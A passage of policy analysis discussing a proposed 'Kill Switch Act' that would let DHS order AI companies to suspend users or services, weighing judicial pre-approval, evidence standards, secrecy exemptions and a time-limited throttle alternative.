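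The Kill Switch Act would provide clearer rules, but a company would still have to obey first and argue later. Customers would have even less protection. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the terms of service. An emergency order could include that measure, and the appeal procedures are only for the company. A journalist or a political campaign that lost access would have to rely on the company to object, or find another route into court. The bill also exempts non-public information that companies give DHS from freedom-of-information laws. That protects security details from attackers, but would make it harder for outsiders to learn whether an order had been justified. (DHS would have to report each order to Congress.)

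Requiring a judge's approval first, as Anthropic proposes, deals with some of these problems but adds a delay, which can be short. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day somebody asks for one, and an order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days. Evidence is the greater difficulty, because in the first hours of an incident the government might have good reason to suspect a danger but be unable to show that 50 people were about to die.

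A throttle could justify weaker initial review than a shutdown, because a mistaken throttle does less damage. Congress could, for instance, let DHS order a cut of up to half for 72 hours on evidence of a credible risk, and require a judge's approval for anything deeper or longer. None of the American proposals described here makes this distinction. The automatic expiry would matter as much as the judge's approval, because without it the company would have to persuade the government that the danger had passed, which took two and a half weeks in June.
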